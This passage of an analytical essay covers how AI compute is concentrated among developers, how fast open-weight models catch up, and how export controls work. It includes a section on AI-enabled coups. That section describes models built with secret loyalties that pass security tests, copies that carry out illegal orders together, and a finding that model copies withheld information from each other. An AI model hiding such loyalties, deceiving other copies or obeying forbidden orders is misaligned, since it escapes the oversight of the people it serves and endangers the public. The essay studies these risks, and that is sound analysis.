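Suppose OpenAI had finished a new model at the end of 2025 and moved its entire fleet of 1.7 million H100-equivalents to it overnight. Epoch AI's median estimate for GPT-5 was 7 million digital workers on about 480,000 H100-equivalents, or roughly 15 workers each. If the new model needed as much compute per worker as GPT-5, the fleet would have run about 25 million workers.

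Twenty-five million AI workers is only about twice as many as could run on the half of the fleet that normally served users. The bigger change would be in what the workers could do. If this was the first model able to do a particular job, the number of AI workers able to do it would go from zero to 25 million in a day. But if the model needed a thousand times as much compute per task, as *Implications of the inference scaling paradigm for AI safety* suggests early systems might, there would be only 25,000.

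Outsiders would almost certainly notice such a move, because around a billion people use OpenAI's products and would lose access. But the company could switch only its research and training chips, which would run about 13 million workers without customers noticing. It would have to stop its own experiments, and if it wanted the new workers to do AI research, it would need to keep some of those chips free for their experiments. Even so, a company could make a very large internal deployment in a few days with little sign of it visible to outsiders.

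### Weights without chips

If a group with few chips obtains a model's weights and can rent 1,000 H100-equivalents, it could run about 15,000 copies of a model like GPT-5 within days. This assumes 15 copies per H100-equivalent, and the uncertainty range in Epoch AI's estimate runs from under 1,000 copies to over 600,000.

Renting its 1,000 H100-equivalents would cost the group somewhere between $18 million and $50 million a year. OpenAI reportedly spent $16 billion on cloud compute in 2025, or very roughly $18,000 per H100-equivalent. Anthropic's deal for Colossus comes to at most $50,000 per H100-equivalent a year.

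This group could grow to a hundred times as many chips and still have less than 1% of all working AI chips, so the world's supply would not stop it from growing by a far larger factor than OpenAI could. Paying for that many chips would take $2 billion to $5 billion a year. Each worker would cost about $1,200 to $3,400 a year to run, so the group might raise the money by selling the workers' output. But the model's developer, which would have about 1,700 times as many chips as the group started with, could sell the same work, and competition would lower the price.

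If the model used 100 times as much compute per task, the group's 1,000 units would run only 150 workers instead of 15,000, and the group would need 100,000 units to run all 15,000.

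## Who gains power when capability follows hardware

A group with a stolen model and 1,000 rented chips would have less than a thousandth of the developer's computing capacity. According to the concentration premise, that ratio determines who gains from AI, because whoever controls the most compute gets any new capability first. But the gains can take three different forms. A company can win a large share of the market for AI services. It can command a large AI workforce, meaning many copies of a model that follow its instructions. Or a company, a government or a few people inside one can gain political or military power that others can't resist.

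Profiting from AI, having access to computing hardware and being able to seize it don't always go together. *Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024) describes Meta as giving away its Llama models and earning nothing from them, while reportedly stockpiling hundreds of thousands of AI chips. An army can seize a data centre even if it has never rented one.

### How far ahead the leader is

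Epoch AI estimates how much compute five leading developers were using in December 2025 for research, training and serving customers together.

| Developer | Median (million H100-equivalents) | 90% interval | Main source of chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 | rented from cloud companies |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 | its parent, Google |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 | rented from cloud companies |
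| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 | its parent, Meta |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 | its parent, SpaceX |

OpenAI's median is 2.8 times SpaceXAI's but only 10% above Google DeepMind's, whose interval overlaps OpenAI's so much that either company could have been ahead. OpenAI's fleet has quadrupled every year. At that rate, a 10% lead amounts to less than a month of growth, and a 2.8-fold lead to about nine months.

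The intervals are wide because most of these companies don't publish the figures. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) explains that the estimate for Anthropic relies mainly on a memo in which OpenAI described its rival to investors. Anthropic reportedly spent about 42% as much as OpenAI on cloud compute in 2025, but the median estimates put its capacity at 68% of OpenAI's. Cheaper chips, or growth late in the year, could explain the difference. For Google and Meta, outsiders have to guess how each company divides its chips among its AI laboratory, its advertising systems and, in Google's case, its cloud customers.

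How much a 2.8-fold lead matters depends on the returns to compute. At the average slope Mertens and colleagues found, 2.8 times the training compute would raise a test score only from 50% to about 59%. But under Epoch AI's formula for increasing returns, with an exponent of 1, a company with 2.8 times as much compute for both training and inference would produce about eight times as much work. Even so, at the median rate Epoch AI estimated for GPT-5, the smallest of the five fleets could run about 9 million digital workers, so no company on this list has a monopoly on large AI workforces.

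The five together probably used less than half of the world's working AI chips, according to Epoch AI. The rest probably went to smaller developers, open-weight models, and systems used to recommend content, generate video or study biology.

The ranking can also change quickly. Anthropic had about 54% of OpenAI's capacity at the end of 2024 and 68% a year later, if both sets of medians are right. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* estimates that Anthropic's compute spending grows fourfold a year, while OpenAI planned to roughly triple its own in 2026. The narrowing gap suggests that a lead in compute does not reliably produce a larger lead.

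### Renting chips, owning them and making them

OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their compute. Ownership of AI compute is more concentrated than its use. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's total at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024.

During a contract, the tenant decides what the chips do. The owner sets the price and chooses whether to renew, and in a crisis the owner could disconnect the tenant and deal with the lawsuit later. In 2024, Korinek and Vipra worried that Microsoft, which was then OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider and was also developing its own models, could use this position "to strangle OpenAI". OpenAI has since signed up Oracle, CoreWeave, Google and Amazon, which makes it much harder for any one provider to do so.

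Anthropic rents chips from Google and SpaceXAI, which both compete with it. They could hurt Anthropic by taking the chips back, but they would lose a very large customer.

Fewer companies control the earlier stages of production. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) name three stages that a few companies dominate: chip design, fabrication and extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, which prints the finest patterns on a chip. When they wrote, the Dutch company ASML was the only supplier of EUV machines. Nvidia depends on TSMC to make its processors.

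The most quoted figure for chip design overstates how concentrated it is. Korinek and Vipra cite an estimate from early 2024 that Nvidia controlled 98% of the market for data-centre GPUs, the type of chip it sells. But that market excludes the other types of AI chip that Google and Amazon design. By Epoch AI's figures, Nvidia accounted for about two thirds of the AI computing power that all manufacturers had sold by the end of 2025, or over 13 million of roughly 20 million H100-equivalents. Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026) finds that Nvidia's challengers are still mostly failing to displace it in published research, although mentions of AMD's chips nearly doubled in a year.

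These suppliers have a limited kind of power. ASML could stop much of the industry from expanding, but it can't use its lithography machines to train a model.

Compute is also concentrated in a few countries. Poleg, in *Where frontier AI compute is concentrated*, finds that the United States and China account for nearly all the estimated training compute in Epoch AI's database of notable models. These estimates cover only the training of selected models and give little indication of where people run them. Still, a government elsewhere that wants a frontier model will probably have to get it from a foreign developer.

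### Why large developers might grow larger

Developing a model costs a great deal before the first customer arrives, and each further customer costs comparatively little. Korinek and Vipra call this a classic case of economies of scale:

**cost per customer = development cost ÷ number of customers + running cost per customer**

The cost of developing a model includes experiments as well as the final training run, according to Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*. A developer can spread this cost over many industries because the same model can edit a report, find an error in a program and plan a holiday.

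How much an AI company gains from having more customers depends on how its spending is split between developing models and running them. OpenAI's $16 billion cloud bill for 2025 was split about evenly between the two. Suppose a rival had half as many customers but wanted to match OpenAI's research. It would spend $8 billion on development and $4 billion on running the model, for a total of $12 billion, or 50% more per customer than OpenAI. The rival would pay 90% more per customer if development took 90% of OpenAI's budget, and 10% more if it took 10%.

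High running costs weaken economies of scale, and test-time compute and long-running agents both raise running costs. This is probably the best economic reason to doubt that one developer will take the whole market. But high running costs help companies that own their chips, because companies that rent chips also have to pay the owner's profit margin.

A successful developer can put its revenue into more compute, train a better model and win more customers. A smaller company can enter this loop, as Anthropic did, if investors who expect future profits fund compute that its current customers couldn't pay for. In 2025 Anthropic reportedly spent $6.8 billion on cloud compute and had revenue of $4.5 billion, so investors must have paid for much of that compute. In the first quarter of 2026 its annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion, which helped it rent far more.

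Korinek and Vipra compare AI with the digital platforms of the early 2000s, where years of fierce competition ended with a few dominant companies. Some of the forces behind that outcome are weaker in AI. A social network becomes more useful when a user's friends join, but a chatbot user gains little from other people using the same chatbot. User data helps developers improve their models, though it isn't the main source of quality. In both cases, many people stay out of habit with the service they already use.

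Korinek and Vipra worry more about the rising cost of staying at the frontier. Suppose each developer has to spend $10 billion a year on development, and the industry earns $50 billion a year after paying to run its models. The market can support five developers. If development costs triple while those earnings only double, it can support three. They think this pressure contributed to several deals in 2024 in which a large company hired away a smaller developer's founders and staff, as Microsoft did with Inflection AI. They don't claim to know whether costs or expected profits will grow faster.

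They also describe an "intelligence feedback loop", in which the company with the best internal model makes faster progress on the next one. If further progress doesn't become difficult too quickly, the leader could keep extending its lead. This is the strongest economic argument for the concentration premise, but it depends on the same research loop that Cunningham and colleagues thought was probably not yet strong enough to sustain itself.

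So far, leads have been short. In September 2023, GPT-4 was clearly ahead of every other model. By November 2024, 16 developers had models that surpassed the original GPT-4. On a popular leaderboard where users compare two answers to the same request, the top model had only a 58% chance of beating the one from the fourth-ranked developer. xAI had reached third place within 17 months of its founding. OpenAI's lead in the market has lasted longer than its technical lead. At the end of 2023, services based on its models received 69% of all spending on generative AI, and a year later the company was still well ahead in users and revenue.

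### From market share to an AI workforce

When a company sells access to ten million copies of its model, the customers decide what those copies do, within limits the company sets. To use the copies as its own workforce, the company would have to turn those customers away.

Epoch AI notes that a developer may lack operational control over the hardware that cloud companies use to serve its models, in which case it can't move those chips to research. Amazon, Google and Microsoft also offer Anthropic's models through their own cloud services, which probably took about 10% of Anthropic's compute in 2025. Microsoft's service for OpenAI's models may have used up to a quarter as much compute as OpenAI's whole fleet.

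In the short run, a laboratory must divide its chips between serving customers and running its own AI workforce. A laboratory with a million H100-equivalents and few customers could use nearly all its chips for its own work, while a competitor with more customers would need more of its chips to answer their questions. Over several years, however, market share helps a laboratory build its workforce because revenue pays for hardware.

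An AI company could most easily use such a workforce to work on its own models, because the copies would need other people's permission to do much outside the company.

### AI workers and coups

Rulers have always needed other people's cooperation. A general who wants to seize the capital needs soldiers to march on it, and afterwards needs police and officials to carry out orders. The Soviet coup of August 1991 collapsed within three days, partly because commanders refused to storm the Russian parliament.

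In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that advanced AI could remove this check, even in established democracies. If machines can do the work of soldiers and officials, a few people could seize power without persuading anyone else to help. They describe three ways this could happen:

- A head of state or military leader replaces human staff with AI systems that are loyal to that leader personally.
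- The leaders of an AI project build a secret loyalty into a model. It passes security tests, the armed forces deploy it, and it later acts for the people who built it.
- A few people in an AI company or a government have exclusive access to superhuman skill in weapons development, strategy, persuasion or hacking, and use it to gain power step by step.

Having the most compute matters much more for some ways of gaining power than for others. A president who wants obedient security services needs legal authority over them and enough chips for the job, which may be far fewer than the largest AI company has.

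The danger from a secret loyalty in an AI model could depend more on the model's market share than on how much hardware its developer has. If every ministry and every branch of the armed forces uses the same model, a hidden instruction in its weights is present in all of them. A small developer that supplied a whole army would pose a greater risk of this kind than a large one that mostly served advertisers. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar therefore recommend that governments buy AI for critical systems from several independent providers.

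Exclusive access best fits the premise that capability is concentrated where the hardware is. The company with the most compute is likely to have the strongest model first, can run the most copies of it, and can use those copies internally before anyone outside the company has tested the model.

This argument is about what could happen with systems much more capable than today's. Occupying a building takes soldiers or robots, which software alone can't provide. The plotters would also have to trust their own AI systems, and developers can't yet reliably predict what a model will do in a new situation. But the plotters wouldn't need to replace everyone whose cooperation matters, because replacing the units or officials most likely to refuse could be enough.

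### One model in a million copies

Daniel Kokotajlo, who founded the AI Futures Project and wrote *AI 2027*, thinks there could be few decision-makers even if there are many copies of AI models. In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez in September 2025, he said that returns to scale in large training runs and data centres would leave one to five companies with nearly all the most capable AI. Each company might have one to three top models, with a million copies of each. If those models were superintelligent, he said, about ten "minds" would in effect decide almost everything.

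A coup could be easier to carry out with AI than with soldiers, because each soldier decides whether to obey. Among a million soldiers, some will desert, warn a journalist or arrest their commander. A million copies of one model have the same training, so if one copy would carry out an illegal order, most of the others probably would too.

Copies of the same model don't always act as one. Yadav and colleagues found that copies withheld information from each other, and copies that serve different customers have different instructions and information. But copies that don't share information could still all obey the same forbidden order.

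If developers learn to control a model's values precisely, somebody will have to choose those values. Kokotajlo fears that it would be a chief executive or, at most, about a hundred people. Without international coordination, he doesn't expect progress to be spread among millions of people who own small clusters of chips. As a more realistic alternative, he proposes keeping the few large models and letting everyone vote on their values, with a share of the profits for all. The vote would mean little unless someone independent of the company could check that the model had the chosen values and that the company wasn't also running a different model.

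### What could hold a leader back

A company that tried to turn its compute into political power would face powerful opponents. Based on figures for December 2025, four other developers could each run millions of AI workers and use them to find security holes or expose a disinformation campaign. A government that already bought AI from several developers would not depend on the company it was trying to stop.

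The company would also be easy to cut off. No one can hide or move a data centre that draws hundreds of megawatts. The cloud owner can disconnect the tenant, the state can cut the power or arrest the managers, and chip suppliers can refuse further deliveries. OpenAI and Anthropic are particularly exposed because other companies own the buildings they rely on. Any developer needs customers and investors to pay for next year's chips, and most of them would presumably leave a company that openly defied the law.

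The stakes may also be lower than the argument about coups assumes. Korinek and Vipra cite one economist's 2024 forecast that AI would add only 0.07% a year to growth over the following decade. If AI's effects are that small, they write, concentration in the AI market will matter little in economic history.

Together these are strong reasons to doubt that an AI company could overpower a government that wanted to stop it. But they hold only if someone notices in time. A company can use many AI workers internally with little outward sign, and Kokotajlo considers it unacceptable that the public might learn six months late that a company had fully automated its research. Some possible opponents also have reasons to help the company. A cloud provider may own shares in an AI company that rents its hardware, and competing developers could decide to work together.

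The checks are weakest when the government itself is the danger. A president who controls the security services is the one who would normally order the power cut or the arrests. Competing developers would help only if some of them refused to work for the government, but the government could threaten to take away their licences, contracts or chips. Concentrated compute and existing political power are most dangerous together in this case, because the state can supply the legal authority and physical force that an AI company lacks.

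### Hardware as a point of control

Governments that want to limit any of these dangers have good reason to start with chips. Sastry and colleagues list four advantages of this approach. Large data centres are detectable because they need thousands of chips and a lot of power. Sellers can refuse to sell hardware to a buyer, whereas data, algorithms and trained models are easy to copy. Regulators can count computing power and check the count. And because few companies make the key components, a rule that binds them covers most of the world's supply.

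A regulator could use these properties to find out who is building advanced AI, to direct chips towards some uses and away from others, or to enforce a ban. But a regulator with enough control to stop a dangerous project can also favour its allies. If a government could switch off any AI chip remotely, it could stop a company that was preparing a coup, but it could also stage a coup itself by shutting down every company except the one helping it. Sastry and colleagues list the centralisation of power among the risks of their own proposals.

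Some measures carry less of this risk. A public register of large data centres would give competitors, journalists and parliaments the same figures as the government. Requiring cloud companies to report large training runs to an agency gives that agency private knowledge, but no direct power to stop anything. A remote off switch gives its holder the most power of the three, so it needs the strongest safeguards.

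Multiparty control is one way to divide the power. A risky training run could start only if several parties approved it, so no party could authorize its own run alone, although each might be able to block everyone else's.

Kokotajlo wants governments to track chips for another purpose, to verify an agreement between the United States and China. Neither country is likely to stop racing on trust alone, because the other could be running self-improving AI in a secret data centre. He thinks inspectors would need to account for a very large majority of the chips, so that any hidden ones would be too few to pose a serious threat. He considers it relatively easy to find out where chips are and whether they are switched on. It will take more research to tell whether they are training a model or only running one, and more still to do this without exposing state secrets.

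Competition policy helps other companies catch up instead of giving someone the power to stop the leader. Korinek and Vipra suggest that governments could make leading developers share research results and quickly give outsiders access to their most capable tools. They add that this could be unsafe if the tools are dangerous. A government therefore has to weigh the risk that only a few people will have a dangerous capability against the risk that many will.

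Sastry and colleagues recommend exempting small-scale computing from controls, protecting privacy, reviewing the controls regularly, and using them only where acting after harm has occurred would be too late. They also warn that better algorithms and hardware reduce the compute that a given capability requires. A regulator who wants to control that capability must therefore keep lowering the compute threshold. If the threshold fell far enough, it would cover universities and ordinary businesses, giving whoever enforced it power over them too.

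## How quickly capabilities spread

Improvements in algorithms and chips let smaller developers build models as capable as last year's best. They also force regulators to keep lowering compute thresholds. By most recent measures, the best open-weight models match closed models that came out two to seven months earlier. Falling costs alone can't explain such a short lag. A group that obtains a model may still lack the chips to run many copies of it.

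### Access and performance

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) distinguishes two effects of falling costs. The access effect is that a given capability costs less to reach over time. In 2017 it cost over $1,000 to train a program that could classify the photographs in ImageNet, a standard test collection, with 93% accuracy. By 2021 it cost $5. The performance effect is that a given sum buys more capability over time. With $1,000, a developer could train a better classifier in 2021 than in 2017.

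They describe the link between money and performance in two steps:

**performance = f_a(f_h(investment))**

Here f_h converts dollars into operations and improves with better chips, while f_a converts operations into performance and improves with better algorithms. The computing power that a dollar buys has doubled about every two years, and the compute needed for a given accuracy on ImageNet has halved about every nine months. Together, these trends cut the cost of reaching that accuracy about 3.6-fold a year, which is close to what the ImageNet prices imply.

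Pilz and colleagues imagine a large company, a smaller firm and an individual, each with a fixed budget. The large company reaches a new capability first. The smaller firm can afford it a few years later, and eventually the individual can too, but by then the large company has something better. The same improvements that make a capability affordable to others also help the large company advance, so the capability can spread widely without the large company losing its lead.

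The value of that lead depends on the task. Programs have read handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so a post office gains almost nothing from a more accurate program, and followers can catch up. Pilz and colleagues call this a performance ceiling. In share trading or a lawsuit, the reward depends on being better than the opponent, and a small margin can bring most of it. Some capabilities are useful only above a threshold. Language models, for example, became useful for chatbots only once they could write coherently. The first developer to pass such a threshold has little competition for a while.

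Assuming fixed budgets overstates how well followers can keep up, because leaders' budgets can grow. GPT-3 cost OpenAI about $4.6 million to train in 2020, while GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million. The model of how capabilities spread also assumes that everyone gets the same improvements, but OpenAI published the design, data and algorithms of GPT-2 and almost none of these for GPT-4.

### How long a follower should have to wait

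Suppose the cost of a given capability falls by a factor of g each year, and the leader spends R times as much as a follower. After t years, the capability costs 1/g^t of what the leader paid. The follower can afford it once g^t equals R, so

**lag in years = ln R / ln g**

| Leader's spending ÷ follower's (R) | Costs fall 3-fold a year | 10-fold a year | 50-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.1 years | 1.0 | 0.6 |
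| 100 | 4.2 years | 2.0 | 1.2 |
| 1,000 | 6.3 years | 3.0 | 1.8 |

Each further tenfold spending advantage over a follower extends the leader's head start by the same amount, which is one year if costs fall tenfold a year. The head start is shorter if the follower's budget grows. If costs fall threefold a year and the follower also triples its spending each year, a hundredfold disadvantage takes 2.1 years to overcome instead of 4.2.

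The formula applies to the cost of using a model as well as the cost of training one. For the cost of use, R is the ratio between what two users can pay for the same task.

Estimates of g vary widely. *Open models match closed AI, but deployment remains real hurdle*, in Business Standard, reports Mozilla's calculation that running a model as good as GPT-4 cost about $20 per million tokens three years ago and costs about $0.40 now. That is a 50-fold fall, or 3.7-fold a year. In November 2025, Gundlach and colleagues estimated that the cost of a given level of benchmark performance falls five- to tenfold a year. Epoch AI has estimated about 50-fold a year for the price per token, and Ruiloba Portilla estimated 73-fold for the cost of running a standard set of tests.

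Some of this disagreement comes from measuring different things. If the price per token falls tenfold but the new model uses five times as many tokens, the cost of the task only halves. Prices also include a profit margin. Mozilla attributes much of the decline to competition from open-weight models, so part of the price trend is a result of diffusion rather than a cause of it.

The saving from using an open-weight model instead of a comparable closed one varies widely, even within one set of tests. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, cybersecurity tasks cost $6.12 each with the Chinese model GLM-5.2 and $15.17 with Claude Opus 4.6, a comparable closed model from four months earlier, which is a 2.5-fold saving. The saving was 45-fold for DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese model, with tasks costing $0.28 compared with $12.50 for its closed counterpart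 from five months earlier. These figures use list prices and cover only tasks that both models in a pair always solved, so they leave out the hardest work.

Even on the fastest of these trends, 73-fold a year, a follower with a hundredth of the leader's budget would lag by about 13 months.

### The lags that researchers have measured

Actual lags are much shorter. Jack Edwards and Luke Emberson of Epoch AI calculated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January, or 8 points on Epoch's Capabilities Index. In an earlier Epoch calculation, the gap was three months, or 7 points.

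*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives the most recent figures. It compares each major open-weight release with the first publicly available closed model that scored at least as high on an index of many tests, and counts the days since that closed model came out. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 175 days behind on 1 December. The lag grows by a day every day until a better open model appears, so Kimi's had reached 93 days by 3 December.

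The measured lag also depends on the direction of the comparison. In Epoch AI's data, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 in April 2026. Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 five months earlier, and GPT-5 had scored 150.0 eight months earlier, though the uncertainty ranges of all three scores overlap. The lag is five months if it is measured from when a closed model first beat Kimi's score, but eight months if it is measured by how long GPT-5's owner kept its lead over Kimi. The second measure is more useful to a company that wants to know how long it will have a capability to itself.

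Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports that Mozilla, using METR's time horizons, found that open models lag closed ones by 4.4 months. By Mozilla's calculation, the horizon of open models doubles every 3.9 months and that of closed models every 5.5. At those rates, open models would catch up in under a year, but two fitted lines are weak evidence for that projection. Mozilla also campaigns for open models, and its chief technology officer has described the report as partly advocacy. Mozilla's history of benchmark scores gives little reason to expect the gap to close steadily. The gap in scores shrank from 8 percentage points in January 2024 to almost nothing in February 2025, then widened to 3.3 as closed reasoning models pulled ahead.

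Cybersecurity has had somewhat longer lags. In July 2026 AISI reported that leading open models were 4 to 7 months behind closed ones, compared with 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as closed models from four months earlier. On a simulated attack against a company network, which would take an expert about 20 hours, it got only as far as a model from almost seven months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse on the network than a closed model from seven months earlier, which was not the best of its time. AISI gives the network results less weight because it has only a few such simulations, but the results suggest that a follower can match the leader on short tasks before long ones.

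Those tests took place soon after Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, two frontier models from April 2026 that were among the largest advances in cyber capability AISI had seen. AISI said it could not predict from its results whether open models would repeat those advances. At first, open models did not. The Decoder reports that Moonshot's Kimi K3 trailed the leading American models by a wide margin in a joint British and American evaluation. Zhipu then released GLM-5.3, which Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, puts 6 to 7 months behind the frontier on an Epoch AI index of cyber tests.

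| Measure | Open-weight models | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, general capability | best models since January 2026 | 4 months on average |
| Mozilla, time horizon | best models to September 2026 | 4.4 months |
| Raschka, general capability | Kimi K3.1 Pro, at release | 64 days |
| Raschka, general capability | Amazon Ergo, at release | 175 days |
| AISI, cyber | GLM-5.2 | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry, cyber | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

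All of these lags start when a closed model becomes known outside its company. Raschka points out that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, which would make the true lags longer.

### Shortcuts

Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 with 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP and that OpenAI used about 6.6 × 10²⁵ for GPT-5, 11 times as much. Kimi K2.5 came out less than six months after GPT-5 and scored 148.2 to GPT-5's 150.0. Both compute figures are counts of operations, so cheaper chips don't affect the comparison, and only better methods can close the gap. If methods improve threefold a year, overcoming an elevenfold disadvantage should take 2.2 years. Even if they improve tenfold a year, it should take more than a year. The estimate for GPT-5 is speculative, and GPT-5 may have used its compute inefficiently, but Moonshot probably also had help that this calculation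 leaves out.

Followers benefit partly from what the leader has learned. A follower that knows which method worked doesn't have to repeat the leader's failed experiments. Frontier companies now publish much less than before, but Pilz and colleagues note that methods still spread through leaks, independent discovery and employees who change companies. Just knowing that something is possible can also save a follower from spending money on the wrong approach.

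Distillation can save much more compute, because the student model learns from answers that an expensive teacher model has already worked out. Anthropic and OpenAI accuse Chinese laboratories of distilling their models, but they also compete with those laboratories, and outsiders can't easily check how much of a model's ability came from another company's outputs. The Decoder suggests that distillation may help explain Kimi K3's poor results on cyber exploits, possibly because a closed model that refuses to write exploits supplies few examples for a student to learn from.

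A hospital or a criminal gang that downloads published weights needs no training budget, so the ratio R in the formula no longer matters. The world's lag is then the lag of the best company that publishes its weights. A few companies could therefore lengthen the four-month lag by deciding to stop publishing. Meta gave away its Llama models but offered Muse Spark, from April 2026, only through its own services, and Alibaba did the same with Qwen3-Max. Even if every company stopped publishing tomorrow, people would still have the models they had already downloaded.

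Theft is the only shortcut to a model its owner has never released. Pilz and colleagues list competitors, states and major terrorist groups as possible thieves. A successful theft could eliminate the lag, and the public might not learn of it.

### Whether small budgets catch up

In *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, Hans Gundlach, Jayson Lynch and Neil Thompson argue that diminishing returns will eventually bring cheap models close to the best ones. Their calculation, described in the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's research brief *AI* (2026), compares two developers who each start with a $1,000 training run. The leader's spending grows 3.6-fold a year, while the "meek" developer never spends more than $1,000. Better chips and algorithms help both equally. The gap between their models' losses widens at first and then narrows.

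A simplified version of the calculation shows why. Suppose better chips and algorithms together make each dollar of training four times as effective every year. The meek developer's effective compute then grows fourfold a year and the leader's grows 14.4-fold. Suppose also that the loss above its floor falls as the 0.15th power of effective compute, which is close to the exponent for Hoffmann's experiments. Both developers start with a loss of 1 above the floor:

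| Year | Meek developer's loss above the floor | Leader's | Gap | Years until the meek developer matches the leader's current model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.54 | 0.30 | 0.23 | 2.8 |
| 10 | 0.13 | 0.02 | 0.11 | 9.2 |
| 20 | 0.016 | 0.0003 | 0.015 | 18.5 |

The gap in loss peaks in the fourth year and has almost disappeared by the twentieth. Yet the lag in time keeps growing. "Convergence" here means that the models make nearly the same number of errors, and it doesn't mean that the follower gets the leader's abilities any sooner. (The leader could not keep this up for 20 years, since its last training run would cost more than the whole world produces in a year. Once its spending stopped growing, the lag would stop growing too.)

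The argument depends on how much the last small reduction in error matters. As the gap between the two models shrinks, a reader needs more text to tell them apart, and the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy expects users to find this increasingly difficult. A company that summarises meetings would then have no reason to pay for the leader's model. But if Gwern is right that models learn the rarest and hardest patterns last, the remaining errors could be the ones that matter in a long proof or a network attack.

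Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson acknowledge exceptions for competition against an opponent, where small differences can have large effects, and for training on synthetic or specially chosen data, which could teach models skills beyond those in human text. Reinforcement learning already goes beyond imitating human text, so the second exception may cover much of frontier AI. The convergence argument is therefore strong for predicting ordinary text and for routine work with a clear ceiling, but much weaker for agents.

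Customers still seem willing to pay for the leading models' advantage. On OpenRouter, a marketplace that sends developers' requests to hundreds of models, eight of the ten most used models in August 2026 were open-weight, according to Tom's Hardware. But closed models took 96% of the revenue there between May and September 2025. The two figures are from different years, and closed models' higher prices account for part of the difference. Even so, many customers chose closed models when open ones were much cheaper.

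### Having a model and running it

Anyone can download Kimi K3, but its weights take up about 1.56 terabytes, and Mozilla's configuration for running it needs at least 64 AI chips. Tom's Hardware puts the minimum at eight Nvidia GB300 chips, with more for heavy use. Mozilla describes such a model as open, but one that most people who have it can't run. On the index Mozilla uses, the best open model that fits on one server scores 10 points below the top, and the best that fits on a single chip scores 23 points below. The lag is therefore much longer than four months for someone with one chip.

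A determined group can still get 64 chips for a day. At the rental prices that OpenAI and Anthropic seem to pay, and if each chip counts as one H100-equivalent, all 64 would cost roughly $130 to $365 an hour. Paying a hosting company by the token is even cheaper. AISI estimates that one 100-million-token attempt at its simulated network attack costs about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. But a hosting company can watch what its customers do, so a criminal may prefer to pay more for private hardware.

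Some dangers require only one or a few copies of a model. A person who wants help making a pathogen needs one set of correct instructions, and a gang trying to break into one company needs a few successful runs. The spread of model weights matters most for these dangers, and the leader's ability to run more copies does nothing to prevent them unless someone uses those copies for defence.

Other dangers require running many copies of a model. A government that wants AI to read every citizen's messages, a general who wants to replace soldiers and officials, or a company that wants to automate its research needs enough chips to run millions of tasks at once. Stolen weights are of little use to them without the chips, and Ord's point that inference scaling makes stolen weights less valuable applies mainly to this group. The same model's capabilities can therefore be both concentrated and diffuse,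 with concentration mattering more for large-scale uses and diffusion for small ones.

Attacks on computers fall into both groups. One attack takes a few dollars of tokens, but attacking 100,000 companies once, at $46 each, would cost $4.6 million.

### Export controls

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought about 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median estimate is about a third of China's AI compute, and the upper end would be most of it.

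Nobody can count smuggled chips directly, so Epoch AI made two estimates. The first starts from indictments and press reports, which describe nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents leaving legitimate supply chains. The largest case is an American indictment over $2.5 billion of Supermicro servers. Epoch AI adjusted the total for false allegations and for shipments that never reached China, then scaled it up on the assumption that investigators detect about a quarter of the trade, which gave a median of 530,000. The second estimate, 700,000, multiplies the number of Chinese dealers by the number of chips each one sells. The similar results are reassuring, but the detection rate is largely a guess, and the first estimate would be very different at a rate of 10% or 80%.

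Later evidence also points to a large trade. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China.

On these figures, China got about 1.2 million H100-equivalents legally or from its own factories, and smuggling added about half that amount. If all of this compute had been available for training, the lag formula implies that smuggling cut Chinese developers' lag by two to five months. Smuggling significantly weakened the controls, but the whole country still had only about 1.9 million H100-equivalents, roughly as much as OpenAI alone. Chinese factories can't make up the difference soon. The Council on Foreign Relations calculates that even on very generous assumptions, Huawei would produce 5% as much total computing power as Nvidia in 2025 and only 2% as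 much in 2027.

The controls also generally let Chinese companies rent chips in foreign data centres, and Epoch AI's estimate leaves those chips out. The rules also change, and for a time China's own government was holding back the supply. By early March 2026 Nvidia had made about 250,000 H200 chips to meet Chinese demand, according to the Institute for Progress, then reportedly stopped because it was waiting for import approval from Beijing.

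Chinese developers release models that score a few months behind the frontier on tests. This makes the export controls on chips look weak, but nobody knows how far behind those developers would be with unlimited chips, or whether they would be behind at all. The controls probably limit test scores less than they limit how many copies of a model Chinese companies can run and how many experiments they can try. Model weights can be sent across a border in hours, but chips have to be smuggled physically, which is much harder for a million chips than for 64.

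### Thresholds on training compute

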